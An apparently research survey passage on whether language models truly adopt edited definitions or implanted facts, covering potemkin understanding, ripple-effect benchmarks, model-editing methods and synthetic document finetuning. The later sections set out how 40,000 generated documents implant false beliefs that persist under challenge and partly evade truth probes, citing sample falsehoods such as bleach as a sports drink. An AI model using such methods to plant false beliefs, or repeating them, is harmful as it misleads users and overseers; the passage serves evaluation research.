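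Agreement with a database is therefore weak evidence that a model is following a new definition if its old concept would give the same answers. A tester should choose cases where the old and new definitions give different answers. Planets around other stars are such cases for the IAU's definition, although Allen's scoring counts rejecting them as an error. For a definition that refers to social position, the tester would have to write descriptions that state the position and omit the usual signs of gender.

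### Why a correct definition is better evidence about people

These results are less surprising if models often fail to use definitions that nobody has edited. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

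Mancoridis and colleagues use exams to explain why such a combination matters. No exam covers every possible use of a concept, but a few questions are usually enough to test a person, because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in the haikus they write.

To make this precise, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that marks each piece as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S\subseteq\mathcal{X}$ for which

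$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for all }x\in S \implies f=f^*.$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the right interpretation, $f^*$. This guarantee applies to language models only if they misinterpret concepts in the same ways people do. A model with "potemkin understanding" answers every keystone question correctly, but its interpretation differs from $f^*$. The term refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only painted fronts.

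Suppose, for example, that people interpret "planet" in only three ways. Some know the IAU's conditions and apply them, some count any large round body that orbits the Sun, and some go by nine names they learned at school. Asking people for the definition is then enough to identify the first group. But a model could recite the IAU's conditions and still count any large round body that orbits the Sun, which would be a fourth interpretation. It would pass the test, and an examiner who expected only the three human interpretations would have no reason to ask anything else.

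The argument is stronger for edited models. An unedited model learned its definition along with everything else it read about the subject. When an engineer fine-tunes a model on the definition alone, the training rewards only the keystone answer. A correct answer afterward is therefore evidence that the training worked, but very little evidence that the model's concept changed.

The seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then looked at how often a model that had given a correct definition failed to use it:

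| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | .55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain constraints | .40 | 40% |
| Change an example so that it does or doesn't fit | .40 | 40% |

The first reported rate is twice the actual share of errors because it is scaled so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The models were therefore better at classifying examples than at producing them, even though the reported error rate is higher for classification.

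No human participants did the same tasks, so it is uncertain how unusual it would be for a person to define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, and some are convincing. But people also misapply definitions they can state, and some of the tasks were less clear-cut than others. For the psychological concepts, the models had to find biases in online forum posts, where even experts might disagree. If $\mathcal{F}_h$ is messier than the argument assumes, asking for a definition is a weaker test of people too. The conclusion about models would still hold, since it requires only that models make one kind of error that the exam was not designed to catch.

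Asking more questions improved the results only modestly in a simulation by Mancoridis and colleagues, who required a correct definition and several correct classifications before they checked ten further answers. But getting all ten right is a strict standard. A model that got each question right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$).

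They also tested whether models contradict themselves, by asking each one to write an example or non-example of a concept and later asking it to classify what it had written. GPT-4o gave conflicting answers in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%. o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2%. A model with stable but mistaken concepts would also do well on this test, so o3-mini's low rate doesn't show that its concepts are correct.

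In a second automated test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded deliberately wrong answers it had written. o3-mini failed this test about a third of the time, roughly as often as the average model. Mancoridis and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve wrong answers. But the test also counts arithmetic errors as failures, so the result may not be a lower bound on how many concepts a model misunderstands.

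These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the error rates are best read as historical. The keystone argument does not depend on these rates, because it concerns what a correct definition can prove, and an engineer can still train even the most capable model on a definition alone.

### Counterexamples as a test

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, gave newer models a task that depends on both a definition and its instances. One copy of a model receives a definition and has to find a counterexample. Another copy repairs the definition, and the process repeats. One starting definition of "game" was "an activity done for fun". A model gave the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player, who may not be having any fun although poker is still a game. All the judges accepted this as a good counterexample.

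To find a counterexample, a model has to work out what the definition implies about a case and compare that with how it would otherwise classify the case. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model when Drucker and Mahowald wrote, often failed to do this. Five people with training in philosophy, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 of its counterexamples from early rounds and accepted an average of 32%. In one failure, the definition of "neighbor" required people to live close together. The model described a rural family whose nearest neighbor was two miles away, but two miles can count as close in the countryside.

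More rounds did not lead to much better definitions. In chains that combined GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 in fifty rounds, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%. Part of that fall is to be expected, because the starting definitions were deliberately simple and their obvious flaws were fixed first. But the repairs often consisted of adding exceptions to a list, and some conditions disappeared from a definition and returned a few rounds later.

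The 32% should not be treated as a measure of how well Opus 4.5 understands the concepts. Inventing a good counterexample is harder than classifying a case, and nobody asked people to produce counterexamples under the same conditions. The judges also disagreed with each other fairly often. Whether children's make-believe counts as a game is debatable, and a model that gets it "wrong" may just have a slightly different concept of a game.

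The same task could be quite informative for an edited model. A tester could give the old definition, that a planet is any large round body orbiting the Sun, and ask for a counterexample without mentioning the new definition. A model that had adopted the IAU's concept should be able to name Pluto and explain that it has not cleared its orbit. To catch a model that had only memorized that example, the tester could rule out Pluto and the other named dwarf planets and ask for an invented case.

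Someone would then have to judge the answers, and the obvious shortcut is to use another language model, as Wang and colleagues did for definitions. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the counterexamples, while people accepted 32% of them. It was more lenient than the human judge in 96 of the 108 cases where they disagreed. A tester who relied on such a judge could easily overestimate how well an edit had worked.

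## Whether an edit carries through to related facts

When one fact changes, others often have to change with it. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Most experiments on ripple effects edit single facts about people and places, which should be easier than giving the model a new definition.

### Six tests of one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark built from facts in Wikidata. Some of its edits add facts too recent to be in an older model's training data, and others are false, such as making London the capital of France. Each edit comes with roughly 20 to 25 questions of six kinds. One edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The last column below gives a counterpart for the planet edit, which is not in the benchmark.

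| Test | After the Prince edit | After the planet edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | A planet cannot share its orbit with many similar bodies |
| Compositionality I (a further fact about the new object) | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | The discoverer of the outermost planet is Johann Galle, who found Neptune |
| Compositionality II (another route to the subject) | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | The body that Tombaugh discovered in 1930 is not a planet |
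| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | Pluto is not a "planète" in French |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Mars is still a planet |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | Tombaugh is still Pluto's discoverer |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had taken hold, and only questions that the original model could answer. These are the average scores for GPT-2 XL with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to compute the change in the weights:

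| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

Subject aliasing was much easier, and the edits scored at least 86.8% on it in every setting. They carried over to Prince's full name, but usually not to the facts that follow from his having a new sibling. The low scores for relation specificity show a different kind of failure, because those answers should not have changed.

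A wrong answer after an edit also doesn't mean the model kept its old belief. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits and found the original answer in 20.5% of them. In 45% the model gave an evasive reply such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a different wrong answer or produced unrelated text.

Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. If they are right, a common concept like "planet" should be even harder to edit consistently.

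Putting the edit in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. The prompt began with "Imagine that", stated the new fact and then asked the question. On average, this method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. GPT-3, whose weights the researchers could not edit, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three parts of the benchmark. It scored lower on logical generalization, between 31% and 69%, partly because it often declined to answer.

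MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues released the same year, focuses on questions that take several steps to answer. For the planet edit, one such question would be "Who discovered the outermost planet?" A model has to exclude Pluto, identify Neptune as the outermost planet and recall that Galle discovered it. A correct answer is good evidence that the model combined the edit with other knowledge, since the edit never mentions Galle. A wrong answer is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which step failed.

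### Methods designed to produce ripples

In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) work out some of an edit's consequences in advance and insert them as extra edits. Their program searches Wikidata for regularities, such as that a person's mother is usually the spouse of their father, and prompts the language model to accept or reject each rule. If an edit gives Alice a new father, the program prompts the model for the name of that man's spouse and inserts her as Alice's mother.

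With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this rule-based method raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. Across four editing methods on that model, logical generalization rose by 40 to 46 points, but scores on the two compositionality tests rose by only 3 to 14. The rule-based method helps most where its rules supply the answer, so much of the gain probably comes from recalling the extra edits.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether missing background knowledge explains the failures by keeping only questions for which the model already knew the intermediate facts. Without the extra edits, an improved version of MEMIT still scored just 19.5% on logical generalization. The model had both the edited fact and the supporting fact but usually failed to combine them.

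They then added the supporting fact to the prompt. Stich's case of Mrs. T suggests this check for a model that may lack only supporting beliefs. Compositionality rose from 33.2% to 68.4%, and logical generalization from 19.3% to 33.1%. The model can therefore use the edited fact in some inferences when the prompt supplies the other premise. Some of the improvement may come from copying, though, because the supporting fact often contains the answer.

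Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that copying from the edited sentence had also inflated earlier scores on RippleEdits. Of the 2,959 questions in their test set whose answers should reflect the edit, 1,373 had an answer that appears in that sentence. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on the sentence raised accuracy on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, while accuracy on the others fell from 9.2% to 7.8%.

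Their own method, PropMEND, trains directly for ripples. Like MEND, it uses a second network to transform the change that ordinary fine-tuning would make. MEND trains this network so that the edited model can answer paraphrases of the edit. PropMEND trains it on $P$ questions $q_i$ about the edit's consequences, with answers $a_i$, by minimizing

$$L=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde{W}}(a_i\mid q_i),$$

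where $\tilde{W}$ are the weights after the edit. On the RippleEdits questions that copying cannot solve, it reached 22.4%, about the same as stating the new fact in the prompt.

To see how far this training generalizes, Liu, Durrett and Choi invented people and companies and linked them to well-known things. In one text, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and they asked for the currency of the country where he was born. Some test questions used entities (such as countries) or relations (such as currency) that were absent from the second network's training.

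| Test questions | Unedited model | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 6.8% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| Both new | 9.1% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

The larger version had over seven times as many training examples and a second network about twenty times as large. These increases made it nearly perfect on familiar kinds of ripple effects but hardly changed its score when both the entities and the relations were new. The prompt needed no such training and lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

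More recently, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured wanted and unwanted changes together in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, testing five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but the models also lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed. The damage was greater where the facts to preserve were close together in the network's activations. That could be a problem for the planet edit, which has to reclassify Pluto but not eight similar bodies. Huang and colleagues plan the changes to related facts jointly and cancel an edit if the plan looks unlikely to work. They report gains of at least 7% on both kinds of measure.

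### Why some facts change together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something that predicts which ripples succeed. For each fact, they computed a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the model's answer more probable. They then measured the angle between the gradients of the edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$:

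$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

It is easy to see why this might matter. If a training step of size $\varepsilon$ follows the gradient for $x$, the probability of the answer about $y$ changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x)\cdot\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y).$$

Raising one probability also raises the other when the two gradients point the same way, but barely changes it when they are at right angles. ROME and MEMIT do not take exactly this step, but Qin and colleagues found that how well these methods' edits carried through to related facts still correlated with gradient similarity, with correlations as high as 0.85. They haven't shown that the similarity causes edits to carry through.

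How much two facts overlap in a model's weights need not match how they are logically related. In one experiment, models were edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit made "Syria" more likely in both. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. The gradient similarity between English and Chinese was close to zero, and edits made in one language mostly didn't carry over to the other.

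In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that such failures are built into locate-and-edit methods. These methods look for a small change that makes the model produce a chosen word, much as an adversarial attack alters a few pixels to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Neither procedure rewards the model for using the meaning of the input, so an edit may succeed through a shortcut that links a name to a word.

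In one example, an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. Edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and did the same when the prompt ended in "is not". They even answered "English" after an edit saying that her language was *not* English. All nine editing methods failed on negated prompts in all four datasets, and the edited models all did much worse when they had to judge the edited statement true or false.

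This is good evidence that the edits attached a word to a name largely regardless of what the sentence said. It shows less about editing in particular if the same models also handle negation badly for facts they learned in ordinary training. The argument also applies less clearly to synthetic document finetuning, which presents a statement in many different contexts. A similar test for a redefined concept would ask the model which of several bodies is *not* a planet, and whether "Pluto is a planet" is true.

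### Deciding what should follow from an edit

A tester can count a missing ripple as a failure only if it is clear what should have changed, and even in the Prince example this is uncertain. Prince's mother stays the same in the benchmark's illustration, but under one of the logical rules that Cohen and colleagues describe, siblings have the same mother. If their mothers are different, either one of the mothers has to change or Prince and Carminowe are half-siblings. Dong and colleagues met the same problem with fathers. Their program stores both possible updates and lets the user choose.

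In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) list twelve problems, one of which is that an edit can leave open which related beliefs should change. They argue that this problem is common and that philosophers who study belief revision have not solved it. For example, if a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else? The edit doesn't determine the answer, and there is no agreed method for choosing.

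The conclusions someone should draw also depend on what they already believe, so an odd answer from an edited model might be reasonable given its other beliefs. Some consequences are only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but experts could disagree about how much. Edits also usually lack context. "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or an explanation of how the tower got there. A bare redefinition of "planet" similarly leaves out whether astronomers voted for it or somebody made it up for a game.

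Hase and colleagues also list problems that concern the models themselves. A language model learns from many authors who disagree, so it may represent many people's beliefs without having a single set of its own. In that case, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Ordinary training also never requires a model to revise its beliefs as the world changes. They see little reason to expect that a few training steps on one sentence would make a model revise its beliefs rationally.

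Definitions avoid some of this trouble because the engineer can stipulate which inferences the new concept must support, whereas nobody has stipulated what else would be true if Prince had another sibling.

To get a precise standard for factual edits, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from Wikidata, in which some facts depend on others. A person's education, for instance, affects their likely occupation. They trained a small language model on this corpus and compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory. To predict someone's occupation, the ideal reasoner considers every place $e$ where that person may have studied:

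$$P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{person})=\sum_e P(\text{occupation}\mid e)\,P(e\mid\text{person})$$

If an edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied, her most likely occupation changes from Hollywood producer to politician. Hase and colleagues made such edits with LoRA fine-tuning. They then looked separately at the edits that changed the ideal reasoner's answer to a related question.

| Edits that should change a related answer | Before | After |
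|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: agreement with the ideal reasoner | 90% | 100% |
| Related fact: agreement with the ideal reasoner | 97% | 1% |
| Related fact: average error in probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The edit always worked, but the related answer almost never changed with it. The 1% figure depends heavily on the chosen standard. The ideal reasoner in the formula above predicts an occupation only from education, although the corpus also states people's occupations directly. Someone who had repeatedly read that Coates was a Hollywood producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that Coates attended a different university. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models would be possible. The language model was also very small, with 83 million parameters, and its answers were inconsistent with basic logic even before the edit.

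### Whether the old fact can still be deduced

A tester can also check whether the old fact can still be deduced after an edit. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) calls an edit deep up to $n$ steps if nobody can deduce the old fact in $n$ or fewer reasoning steps from what the model retains. Its main example changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. If the edited model still says that Harry is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is part of Hogwarts, a user can recover the old fact in two steps.

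Baser and colleagues collected 100 such chains from Llama-3-8B and edited the model with AlphaEdit, a locate-and-edit method designed to leave other stored knowledge unchanged. The edited model named Ilvermorny when asked directly, but 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts.

They also measure how strongly each chain survives. For chain $i$ with $n_i$ steps, let $R_i$ be the product of the probabilities that the original model gives the expected answer at each step, and $R'_i$ the same product after the edit. Their measure, indirect fact recovery (IFR), is a weighted average that gives shorter chains more weight:

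$$\text{IFR}=\frac{\sum_i (R'_i/R_i)/\sqrt{n_i}}{\sum_i 1/\sqrt{n_i}}$$

A low IFR means that the old fact is hard to recover, but damage to other facts can also cause this. On a larger set of chains in the same model, AlphaEdit had an IFR of 0.51 and ROME had 0.13. ROME also preserved less of the surrounding knowledge, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.89 for AlphaEdit, so it may have broken many chains by disrupting facts that should not have changed.

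The Hogwarts example also leaves open which related fact should change. Perhaps Harry is no longer in Gryffindor, or perhaps Gryffindor has moved to Ilvermorny. The planet edit is clearer. A model could deduce the old conclusion that Pluto is a planet from two premises, that Pluto is a round body that orbits the Sun and that every such body is a planet. The edit should keep the first premise, which is a fact about Pluto, and remove the second, which is the old rule.

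But the requirement would be too strict for a revised concept if it allowed no exceptions, because a chain of questions about Tombaugh's discovery could correctly end with "planet", which is what astronomers called Pluto in 1930.

### Damage to the model's reasoning

A model needs reasoning to carry an edit through to related facts, so an edit that harms its general abilities will also make these ripples fail. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares many editing methods with a simple alternative called SCR, which stores new facts as text outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Portability covers aliases, reversed relations and other inferences from the edit. These are some results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

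| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 36.0% | 42.0% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| ROME, successive edits | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit, successive edits | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR, successive edits | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

The unedited model scored only 15.5% on locality, so the edits did less damage than the low scores suggest. AlphaEdit cut that score by about half, and SCR didn't lower it. SCR also did best on portability by a wide margin, but it answered fewer than half of those questions correctly and makes each reply slower.

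Mathematical reasoning got worse as edits accumulated. After ten edits with ROME, average accuracy had fallen by 2.7 points, and after 100 it was almost zero. AlphaEdit kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, so the damage isn't inevitable. The risk is also smaller for an engineer who changes a single definition than for one who makes hundreds of changes in a row.

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the activations by $c_k$ in direction $k$, the relative size of the shift over $n$ samples is

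$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ reflects the normal variation in that direction. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest $\sigma_k$ is more than 100 million times the smallest, so a tiny shift can be enormous relative to what later layers normally receive. Larger relative shifts went with lower reliability for MEMIT and ROME, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis and do not claim that the low-variation directions carry important meaning.

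In the same case studies, editing a model that reasons before it answers could make the new answer the most likely next word, but the model's reasoning often led back to outdated knowledge. People who had read about Pluto did nearly the reverse, often falling back on the old classification when they answered freely. An edited model may therefore need testing both with and without time to reason.

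### From ripples to concepts

When an edit in these experiments carries through correctly to related facts, this usually shows that the model has combined a new belief with its old concepts. For example, inferring that Carminowe is Prince's sibling because Prince is Carminowe's sibling relies on the ordinary concept of a sibling, in which the relation goes both ways. If the edit had changed that concept, the inference might no longer be valid.

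A test of conceptual change has to keep the facts fixed and check whether the model's inferences change, for instance by asking about the same invented body before and after the edit. Existing ripple benchmarks don't contain such pairs, but their six kinds of question are a useful template.

When an edit doesn't carry through to related facts, how strongly that counts against a new concept depends on what concepts are. If a concept is its inferential role, a model that fails to draw the stipulated inferences lacks the concept, provided that it has the necessary background facts and can still reason. The experiment by Dong and colleagues on questions with known intermediate facts comes close to meeting the first condition. Checking the second requires testing the model's reasoning on unrelated questions.

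If a concept is a classification procedure, the evidence is weaker. A model could sort every body by the IAU's conditions and still give the number of planets as nine, because it recalls the number instead of counting. If a concept is default information, a wrong answer about who discovered the outermost planet is little evidence, since the discoverer was probably never part of that information. On an externalist view, neither right nor wrong answers settle which concept the model's words express.

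Ripples that do appear are only as informative as they are unexpected. Their weight as evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{ripples}\mid\text{concept revised})}{P(\text{ripples}\mid\text{concept not revised})}.$$

If the engineer inserts the consequences as separate edits, as ChainEdit does, the model can recall them and the ratio is close to 1. PropMEND is a less obvious case, because its training questions were about other edits. But the larger version scored 98.5% on familiar kinds of consequence and 17.8% when both the entities and the relations were new, so it had mostly learned to produce the kinds of consequence it was trained on.

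The training therefore has to leave out whole kinds of related facts, not only individual questions. If the training for the planet edit included counts and lists of planets, asking for the number of planets in new wording would be a weak test. Asking who discovered the outermost planet would be a better test, as long as the training had not covered discoverers.

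## Whether an implanted belief is used and defended

A model can draw the right consequences from an edit and still drop it as soon as a user asks "Are you sure?", much as people drop claims they accepted only for the sake of argument. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish this kind of acceptance from belief in language models. It defines belief depth as how far an implanted statement behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and tests whether a model uses the statement in tasks that don't mention it, whether it maintains the statement when challenged, and whether its activations represent the statement the way they represent things it learned normally.

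### From one statement to 40,000 documents

One of the statements Slocum and colleagues implanted is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. They began with an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the statement is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. Such an account can specify details that a bare edit leaves open. If the statement is that gravity follows a different law, for example, the account can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

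A language model then proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and critiqued and revised them. The result was 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per statement. Slocum and colleagues opened each document with a short tag and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, both to stop the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on this mixture with LoRA, using the same next-token task as in its original training.

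With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, models trained on paraphrases of the written account did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect questions. Similarly, a model trained on many rewordings of the IAU's definition would probably answer questions about the definition well but make little use of it elsewhere.

They implanted 24 statements, one at a time, in four classes of plausibility:

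| Class | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of one recent event |
| After the training cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | Nothing in the training data |

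The cake statement is in the egregious class. The probability that the original model assigned to a false statement, in a choice between it and the true one, predicted fairly well how deeply the edit would implant the false belief ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests).

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues tried prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each statement and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the written account into single sentences in the subject-and-object form the method requires. This was a hard test for AlphaEdit, because a sentence about a referendum's margin, for example, has no compact subject and object. Adding more rewordings did not help. Definitions also fit this form badly, so the comparison is still relevant to them.

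### Baking temperatures in tasks that don't mention them

Repeating "450°F" on request shows very little, so Slocum and colleagues gave the edited models tasks in which the temperature would matter. They asked for code for a smart oven and for a web page with a cake recipe. To test a consequence of the statement, they asked about heat-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for rough numerical estimates, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

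Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the implanted statement or the original fact. Models edited with SDF and models given a persuasive prompt both used the implanted statements widely, though less so in practical tasks when the statement was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make models use them. The SDF models also gave the implanted answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the generated documents were in English. The edits that Qin and colleagues studied mostly failed to carry over between English and Chinese.

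Some of this "use" looks more like recall in an unusual context than inference. One implanted statement is that traders unconsciously favor prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model assumed 14 programs with 68 students each. Neither number came from the implanted account, but the answer counted as belief because it cited the account's fictional research and hedge fund. The judge's instructions required such details in numerical estimates, so an estimate that shifted in the right direction without citing them would not have counted. Some of the 40,000 varied documents about hot ovens may well have discussed how fast the ovens wear out, so an answer about that could also be recall.

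The tests show that the information comes up even in contexts far from any direct question, which matters if a concept is default information. They show less about whether the model reasons with it.

### Challenging the edited model

The prompted models lost their apparent beliefs under pressure. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and to answer according to "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The prompted models then gave the implanted answers much less often, and the SDF models only slightly less often. In the Kansas example, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

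Next, Slocum and colleagues showed each model a text that agreed with its implanted statement and asked what was false in it. The SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood, except when the statement was among the least plausible. In a third test, a second model argued against the statement for four turns. The SDF models mostly maintained the statement, and some tried to persuade the second model that it was true.

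Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six statements in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript it wrote that 350°F is common advice, compared the two temperatures and settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained models to use their reasoning to question their beliefs, in which case a future model could behave differently.

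The debates were also less demanding than they sound. In the Kansas transcript, the opponent argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to have changed the law at once. This is a bad argument, because a narrow majority is still a majority, and an informed person who believed the amendment had passed would have been right not to give way. The prompted model ended up apologizing for its "problematic" account after similar arguments, so the two models differ partly in how easily they yield to insistence.

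### Belief and pretense

*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* raises a more basic doubt about such tests, because a high score could mean that finetuning had taught a model to play a part. Llama 3.3 70B, told to pretend that honey spoils quickly and to answer accordingly, scored 100% on four earlier measures of belief, two of them multiple-choice, though nobody would say that it believed the statement. It still scored at or near 100% when the prompt also cast doubt on the statement.

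The post suggests looking for cases where pretending to hold a belief would do harm, since a model that is only pretending should stop in those cases. Its trial, with the false statement that bleach is a good sports drink, was inconclusive. The finetuned model did not recommend bleach to thirsty users, but a comment on the post pointed out that this model had barely learned the statement.

Slocum and colleagues ran both kinds of test. A model instructed to pretend did well on simple questions but badly when told to scrutinize its own reasoning. This conflicts with the result for honey, perhaps because the instructions were worded differently. When a false answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model largely returned to the truth on subtle statements and on events before the cutoff, while the SDF model kept to the implanted version much more often. This is the study's best evidence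 that SDF does more than teach a role.

A tester could test a definition the same way, by giving the model a reason to drop it. If a model applies the IAU's conditions in a quiz but goes back to counting nine planets when a user's plans depend on the answer, it was probably treating the definition only as a rule of the quiz.

### What truth probes find

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to read off some property. Given an activation vector $h$, a linear probe for truth computes

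$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false statements that had nothing to do with the edits, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then applied it to the implanted subjects. An edit counted as successful only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

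Most SDF edits reversed the probe in this way, except the most egregious ones. But persuasive prompts also reversed it, and the prompted models abandoned their claims when challenged. A reversed probe alone is therefore weak evidence that a belief is deep, because the probe may track what the model is treating as true in the current conversation.

The second test was much stricter. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not edited. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, with the correct labels, and tested it on the one left out. They call this adversarial probing because the training searches for any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. If the probe still fails on the subject left out, a linear classifier can't distinguish the implanted falsehood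 from a truth.

The probes identified the egregious and subtle falsehoods. They missed every implanted event from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it.

A probe can separate two groups of statements by any difference between them, so its success does not show that the model represented the other statements as false. The generated documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, because they kept presenting the implanted statement as unexpected. A model could encode that surprise without treating the statement as false, just as a person can remember that a fact came from a startling magazine article without doubting it. When Slocum and colleagues broke one adversarial probe down into more readable features, some responded to how normal or conventional something was, others to false statements, and others to hypothetical scenarios.

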